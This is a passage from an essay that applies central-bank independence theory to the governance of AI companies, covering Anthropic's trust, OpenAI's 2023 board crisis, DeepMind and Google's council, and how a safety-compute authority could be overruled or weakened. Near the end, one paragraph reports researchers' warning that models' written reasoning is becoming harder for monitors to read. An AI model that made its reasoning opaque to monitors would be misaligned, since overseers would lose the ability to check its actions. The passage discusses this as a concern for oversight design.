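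The trust he joined lacks several protections he had at the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, compared with 14 years for a governor's full term. The short term does less harm than it might, because the other trustees decide whether to renew it and the company only gives its views. But a trustee who disagrees with the others about safety will need their approval within a year to stay on.

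Turnover has also been high. The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Three years later only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained. In the research on central banks, frequent changes of governor were often a sign that a bank was less independent than its legal terms suggested. Trustees may leave for harmless reasons, such as a conflict with another job, so their departures don't prove that they were pressured. But frequent turnover makes it harder for trustees to build the knowledge and confidence to oppose an experienced chief executive.

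The trustees are only partly independent of Anthropic financially. They hold no equity, don't share in profits and are paid only for their time, so they would lose no money if a delay cost Anthropic billions. In this respect they resemble the authority in the compute model that doesn't want a lead over rivals. But they have to ask Anthropic for the resources they need to check on it, whereas the Federal Reserve pays its large staff from its own income.

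The no-equity rule also doesn't cover directors, so trustees with no financial stake may have to rely on directors who have one. Anthropic observed in 2023 that companies often pay directors in stock, which brings their interests closer to those of stockholders. Two of Anthropic's own directors are founders with about 240 million shares each.

The trust has no equivalent of a 2% inflation goal. Its legal purpose is to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't require the trustees to give safety more weight than a well-meaning company would, so the extra weight that Rogoff recommends has to come from the trustees' own priorities. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, because its directors must ignore stockholders' interests when they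 decide safety questions.

Anthropic has begun to publish measures of its own success. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. For now, Anthropic sets the goals and does most of the work of assessing its progress toward them. The trust's commentary could become a useful substitute for the statements central banks make about their decisions, and it would be more useful if it included the safety share, which readers could compare from one year to the next.

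Access to the courts is perhaps the trust's weakest point. Lisa Cook could sue to keep her seat at the Federal Reserve, and California can sue over a breach of OpenAI's agreement. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These parties could sue if the trustees became too strict or if they neglected safety, but they would have much less incentive to sue over neglected safety. The public would have no comparable right.

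### From trustee to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. His departure left two of the five seats empty, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of them in October. The other members are Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

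Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee without shares may still have a financial interest in the company. The trustee may hope for a job there, and senior executives at AI companies tend to earn a great deal. The officials in Alesina and Tabellini's model also want to impress future employers. This does little harm if many employers value competence, but it could do a lot of harm if the most likely employer is the company the officials oversee.

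There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. He had been a judge and had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so he had plenty of other choices. He may also bring some of the trust's outlook into Anthropic's management. The larger effect is on the remaining trustees, who now know that the company hires from the trust.

Anthropic could remove most of this incentive by refusing to employ trustees for two or three years after they leave. The rule might deter some good candidates, especially people who know AI well enough to want to work in it. But the trustees' independence is the main benefit the trust offers the public, so the rule still looks worthwhile.

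### Signs of influence

The trust's clearest effect so far is on who sits on the board. It appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, and without it the founders and investors would have filled his seat and the others the trust controls. Having different directors probably changed some conversations, but it is hard to link that to any particular decision about safety.

The trustees also advise the board and Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks. Anthropic made one such decision in April, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The limited release is equally consistent with cautious trustees and with managers who were worried about hacking and would have done the same without advice. A disagreement in which the trustees prevailed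 over the managers would be much better evidence of the trustees' influence, like the formal delays at OpenAI that Kolter described under oath.

A trust that seems to do nothing may be powerless, or it may be powerful enough that managers drop their worst plans because they expect the trustees to object. Publishing the trustees' formal recommendations, perhaps a year late to protect business secrets, would help outsiders tell which is the case.

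### Weak by design, or aimed at something else

Mowshowitz objects that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, so it may not be able to prevail in a serious dispute. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety, so it may not start such a dispute.

The membership supports the second complaint. In 2023 the trust included Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who now serves on OpenAI's safety committee. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Stubbs has since added physics and long experience of large scientific projects, but his career has not been in AI safety. Good judgment in a crisis is valuable, and Rogoff's argument depends more on what an appointee cares about than on technical skill, but trustees who have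 never worked on alignment would find it hard to tell whether a company that gives safety 20% of its research compute should give it 40%. They could ask for advice, but much of it would come from Anthropic.

The designers had reasonable grounds for the failsafe behind the first complaint. Nobody had tried this structure before, and Anthropic thought such things rarely came out right on the first attempt. The trustees choose their own successors, so without the failsafe it might be impossible to correct a trust that went badly wrong. The lawyers also wanted to protect investors, who might not have funded the company's research if five people with no money at risk could do whatever they liked with it. The designers made the required majority rise over time so that the trust could be repaired early but would be hard to undo when AI became more dangerous.

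Lohmann's model of central banks gives this approach some support, because the government in it does best when it can overrule its central banker but loses something by doing so. But that government acts for society. The people who can overrule Anthropic's trust are mostly shareholders, who would gain from a faster capabilities programme while sharing the risk with everyone else. If an override also needed the agreement of someone with no shares, such as a judge or a regulator, the company could still replace a failed trust, but it would be much harder to overrule trustees only because they asked for more safety compute than the founders wanted to give.

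## How an authority is overruled, weakened or abolished

Whoever gives an authority its power can usually take that power back. Bennett McCallum objected to delegation on this basis in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). The government enforces the contract that penalizes its central banker for inflation, so it can waive the penalty once wages are set. McCallum concluded that such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. An AI company could likewise dismiss the person protecting safety research's share of compute when it wants to break its promise to provide that share.

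The other fallacy McCallum identified is that a central bank without a binding commitment must give in to the temptation to inflate. He argued that it can respond to shocks and still keep average inflation low. By the same reasoning, an AI company could keep its word without being forced to. If companies reliably did so, an authority would be unnecessary, but OpenAI's handling of its 20% pledge gives little reason to expect that.

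### The price of going back

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, asked what happens if the government can reverse its decision, but only at a cost. The government announces a penalty for inflation, and the public sets wages. The government can then change the penalty, at a cost that rises with the square of the change, before the central bank chooses inflation. With λ, b and k all equal to 1, as in the earlier examples, inflation comes to

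1/(1 + 4φ)

where φ is the weight the government puts on the cost of reversal. If reversal is free, inflation is 1, as it is under discretion. If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 1.2, cuts it to 0.8 after the public has set wages, and gets inflation of 0.2. Everybody foresees the cut. With φ at 10, inflation falls to about 0.02, but it reaches zero only if the cost is infinite.

Jensen also found that delegation can weaken a government's reputational incentive to keep its promises when the delegation is hard to reverse. Suppose that after a broken promise, the public expects ordinary discretionary policy for one period. A government that runs policy itself gains 0.25 by breaking its promise and loses 0.5 in the next period, so it keeps the promise if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. If it delegates and φ is 1, it gains only about 0.08 and loses only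 0.1, so it keeps the promise only if it values the next period at least 83% as much as this one.

The same thing could happen at an AI company. A moderately strong authority might reassure staff and lawmakers so much that they barely react when the company cuts the share of research compute that goes to safety, because the share is still higher than it would be without the authority.

In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a reply to Jensen, Rotondi (2000) points out that Jensen considers only the government's reputation. A far-sighted central banker can build their own reputation by announcing an inflation target and meeting it. The government then has less to gain from changing the banker's terms, and a large but finite loss from reversing them can be enough to deter it. Somebody like Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, also has a reputation to protect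 outside the company. But that helps only if the appointee still controls the chips after the company changes the terms.

*Deus ex machina* (Bilbiie 2006) argues that a government free to choose the contract will choose a weak one from the start, because a strict one conflicts with its own incentives. Making the contract hard to revise only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to revising it. A company may likewise leave itself a way out when it drafts its authority's powers, before anyone is tempted to use it, so the drafting deserves close scrutiny.

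Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that some institutions are hard to renegotiate. Their example is the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. No AI company has made a commitment nearly as hard to reverse. Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to override even the company's trust, which its designers meant to be hard to undo.

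### Giving way to stay in office

An authority that expects to be overruled may give way first. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates a result from her 1992 model of a government that can overrule its central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. When a shock is large enough to make overruling worthwhile despite the penalty, the banker gives way just enough that the government no longer wants to do it. In ordinary times, the banker sets policy independently. The government therefore gets some of what it wants without ever overruling or dismissing the banker.

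The earlier compute example shows how much an authority might have to compromise. Suppose the authority has an extra weight of 2.2, and outsiders expect a safety share of about 34%, which is what it delivers on average. After they form that expectation, the company can overrule the authority and set the share itself. The gains in the table are in the same units as the company's earlier expected losses, which were 500 without an authority and 347 with this one. The last column assumes that overriding the authority adds 100 to the company's losses.

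| Situation | Authority's preferred share | Company's preferred share | Company's gain from overruling | Share after the authority bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 34% | 27% | 47 | 34% |
| A rival surges by 20 points | 29% | 17% | 147 | 27% |
| The company's desired lead doubles to 40 points | 34% | 17% | 285 | 27% |
| Both at once | 29% | 7% | 489 | 17% |

Doubling the desired lead changes only the company's preferences, and the authority still works from the original 20 points. The company's new leaders might be more ambitious, or its investors might have become more impatient.

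The company's gain from overruling the authority is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their preferred shares. If overruling carries a penalty of 100, the authority can keep the share at most ten points above the company's choice. This limit doesn't constrain the authority in calm times. If a rival surges, the authority gives up about two points, which outsiders might never notice. If the company's ambitions grow at the same time, the authority gives up about twelve. Outsiders who foresaw these concessions would expect a larger shortfall, which would erode the company's lead and increase the temptation a little further.

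A fixed penalty for overriding the authority therefore gives the least protection at crunch time. An override may even hurt the company less then, since reputation matters less to a company that expects to win the race within a year. A contract could make the penalty rise with the stakes, for example by having the company forfeit a share of its revenue instead of a fixed sum. But that penalty would hurt most in an emergency, when the company is most likely to have a good reason to override the authority.

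An authority that nobody has overruled might have been conceding to the company for years. It could make these concessions visible by publishing the share of compute it wants before negotiating. But that would reveal something about the company's plans to rivals, and the authority might then find it embarrassing to change its mind when it hears a good argument. The prospect of a job at the company, like the one Anthropic gave Cuéllar, could also lead an appointee to concede more than is needed to avoid being overruled.

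### Who would punish an override?

Some commitments depend on physical barriers. In one of Lohmann's examples, a general destroys a bridge so that the army can't retreat. Most central banks have no such barrier and rely on an audience that will punish a government for attacking them.

Voters can vote a government out, but they don't follow monetary policy closely. They notice when a central banker loses the job and rarely listen to a complicated excuse. Economists and bond traders can tell a justified exception from a bad one, but there are too few of them to decide an election. The Bundesbank regularly missed its money supply targets, explained each miss to experts, and kept its reputation.

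Germany's regional governments also helped protect the Bundesbank, although they cared very little about inflation. They appointed most of the bank's council and were determined to keep that right. When the federal government reorganised the central bank in the 1950s and again after reunification, their resistance slowed it down and used up some of its political capital.

The public would probably notice if an AI company fired a famous safety researcher, but would be much less likely to notice if it cut safety's share of research compute from 34% to 27%. Evaluators such as METR would understand the cut but have little power to punish it. For OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are perhaps the closest equivalent of the German regions, because they have an agreement to protect even if they have no particular view on compute. An audience can also take the company's side,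 as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

### OpenAI's five days

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Their legal position was strong because they controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote.

The investors had other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, signed it too. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86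 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The directors reversed their own decision, without a formal override by anyone else, because almost all of the company's employees would otherwise have left.

The episode doesn't directly test an authority over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the firing for OpenAI's next board, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later tied the firing more closely to safety, saying Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the directors were removing a chief executive they didn't trust, and the staff might have reacted differently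 to a dispute about compute.

The directors had made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees couldn't assess the charge against the leader they knew, and their shares gave them a reason to take the leader's side. In Lohmann's terms, the board had no informed audience that could tell whether its decision was justified.

An authority with a narrower power might provoke less resistance. Few people would resign because safety's share of research compute rose by five percentage points, especially if they knew the rule when they took the job. The authority could also publish its reasons, apart from business secrets, so that staff hear its side right away. But an authority that could only set the safety share couldn't remove a chief executive who lied to it about how the company was using its chips. It would need someone with stronger powers to act on its complaint.

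### DeepMind's request for independence

Sometimes the owner never grants the authority. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never made the members' names public. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure. They considered one like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks.

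DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse to sign. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computers. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019. As DeepMind's research became more valuable, Google had more to lose by giving up control. Two years after the talks ended, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab.

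Google may have had good reasons to refuse. Shareholders could fairly ask why the company should pay for a laboratory it didn't control. The founders were also asking for independence from Google, which isn't the same as accountability to the public, and an independent DeepMind could have raced to develop AI as hard as any other company.

Founders who want a compute authority should settle its powers before the company takes the money. They could write the powers into the terms of an investment or merger, with a deadline for setting up the authority and a penalty for missing it. They would probably get a lower price, and some buyers would withdraw. They would also be committing to those powers years before anyone knew what the authority needed to do.

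### Google's nine-day council

A company can quickly abolish an authority that exists only by its permission. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One member resigned, another publicly defended staying, and on April 4 Google dissolved the council before it had met.

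The council could only give advice, so it could not have stopped Google from doing anything. Google could abolish it without anyone else's agreement. Doing so caused the company some embarrassment, but probably less than keeping the council would have.

The obvious safeguard is to require an outsider's consent before a company can abolish the authority. The outsider could be a court, a state official or a foundation with no shares in the company. California has a right to advance notice of changes to the powers of OpenAI's committee, which is weaker than a right to consent but prevents OpenAI from abolishing the committee quietly. A company could also transfer some of its chips to a separate safety organisation, so that abolishing the authority wouldn't bring them back. But the company also couldn't use those chips in an emergency, and they would become outdated as it bought better ones.

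A safeguard against abolishing an authority protects badly chosen members as well as good ones. Google's employees objected to who sat on the council, not to oversight itself. If Google had needed a judge's permission to dissolve the council, it would have been stuck for longer with a body that many of its staff didn't trust.

### What the authority hears

Losing access to information could severely weaken an authority even if its formal powers stayed the same. The authority would rely on employees to report problems and on outside auditors to investigate them, but a company controls much of the contact between employees and auditors. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised this concern, although the company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

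*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in for an independent audit. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI insisted that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

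The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. They say the department didn't, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

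Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has given few specifics, perhaps to protect people's privacy or because its case is weak. The researchers have given many specifics, but they are describing their own conduct. Some of what they describe could plausibly have broken a rule, especially as OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the researchers worked on it.

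The firings could make other employees more cautious, whichever side is right. People who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to tell auditors as little as possible. The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the firings were justified.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work. That hasn't happened so far, since METR is among the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November. But employees may still not talk to assessors who have access to a company's building or database.

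Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's lawsuit has since shown that this is not entirely true, because state investigators learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. An authority that can demand documents can learn much that a company doesn't volunteer, if the authority knows what to ask for.

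An authority could protect its sources if the company needed its approval to dismiss anyone who regularly reports to it. Many companies already give the board's audit committee a similar say over the head of internal audit. The authority would also need its own staff, which OpenAI's committee may still lack, and a direct contract with the auditors so that the company couldn't end their work. But requiring approval for dismissals would make it harder to fire someone who really was leaking secrets, and a leaked training method could help a careless rival catch up.

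Besides employees, an authority could lose another source of information, the reasoning that many current AI models write out before they act. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble, but Korbak and his two coauthors warn that it is becoming less useful for monitoring, a problem he had investigated in OpenAI's Astra models. If agents do most of the research and nobody can follow their reasoning, an authority could count the chips assigned to safety without knowing what the agents were doing with them. The three want companies to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring, which would mean giving up any gains in capability that those developments offered.

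### Smaller and later

A company can also leave the authority in place but reduce how much compute it controls. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and the authority requires 34% of it to go to safety. The company then moves 30 units of capabilities work into a new product division that the authority doesn't oversee. The published safety share is still 34%, but it is now 34% of 70 units, so safety gets about 24 units instead of 34.

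To prevent this, the authority's remit could cover every chip the company uses, with a job excluded only if the company proves it isn't research. Larsen and Dean's proposal is similarly strict about work that serves both safety and capabilities. The wider remit would draw the authority into ordinary product decisions, which it would need more staff to examine. Executives could also complain with more justification that the authority was running the business.

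A company can also weaken the authority by delaying its decisions, without changing the rules. It could question the figures, request a second audit, and then take the dispute to a court or arbitrator. If capabilities are growing by 10% a month, as in the first section's example, they will be about 33% higher after a three-month dispute. The authority might win its case after the research it wanted to influence has finished.

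Delay in settling a dispute helps whoever benefits from the arrangements in place until then. Lisa Cook kept her vote at the Federal Reserve while courts considered whether the president could remove her, so delay protected the central bank's independence. In a dispute over compute, the chips would normally stay with the teams that already had them, so delay would favor those teams over the authority. The authority's decision should therefore take effect immediately and remain in force until someone overturns it. A mistaken decision could then do harm before it was corrected, so appeals would need a short deadline.

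A weaker remedy would be to make the company give the safety team every chip-hour it had withheld, perhaps with extra hours for the delay. This would discourage delay for its own sake, but safety research that arrives after a dangerous model is already in use may be of very little use.

### Removing an authority that is wrong

All these safeguards would also protect an authority that was making bad decisions. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004) that it is neither possible nor desirable to bind one's successors, because later generations will know things that earlier ones didn't. His argument applies even more to AI safety, where experts still disagree about how large the danger is and how best to reduce it.

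In the compute example, a suitable override cost might be 500. Suppose the danger calls for a 40% safety share but the authority insists on 80%, as outsiders expect. The company would gain 900 by overruling it, far more than the gains in the table. An override cost of 500 would therefore protect the sound authority in all four situations and still let the company remove this one.

A smaller mistake is harder to deal with. If the authority insists on 60%, the company gains 400 by overruling it. If overruling it costs 500, the authority stays and wastes a fifth of the company's research compute. If the cost is 300, the company can remove it, but can also overrule a sound authority when a rival surges and the company's ambitions grow. No single cost allows the company to remove the mistaken authority while protecting the sound one. These figures measure only the company's loss, and society might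 accept a good deal of wasted compute to avoid losing a sound authority at the worst moment.

Lohmann suggests designing an institution with a planned breaking point, an idea borrowed from engineering, where a cheap part is meant to fail under stress to protect the rest of the machine. The gold standard had no such breaking point, so abandoning it did great damage. Germany, by contrast, reorganised its central bank twice with little disruption to the economy.

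In an emergency, a company could be allowed to suspend the required safety share of compute for 30 days. The authority would stay in office and keep its access to information, and the requirement would return automatically when the 30 days ended. This would let the company deal with a crisis without abolishing the authority, though it might be tempted to declare an emergency every few months.

An outside check could limit that abuse. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared study an agent who knows more than its principal and always wants to go further than it should. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can do as it likes up to the threshold, and if that is too restrictive, it can request an audit and take whatever action the audit justifies. For compute, the threshold would be a cap on capabilities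 research. A company that reported a dangerous rival could exceed the cap once an auditor had confirmed the threat.

At crunch time, the main drawback of an audit would probably be the delay, because a company facing a real emergency couldn't wait three months for permission. Auditors who already worked inside the company and knew its systems might answer within days, but they would find it much harder to check a claim about what a rival was doing in secret.
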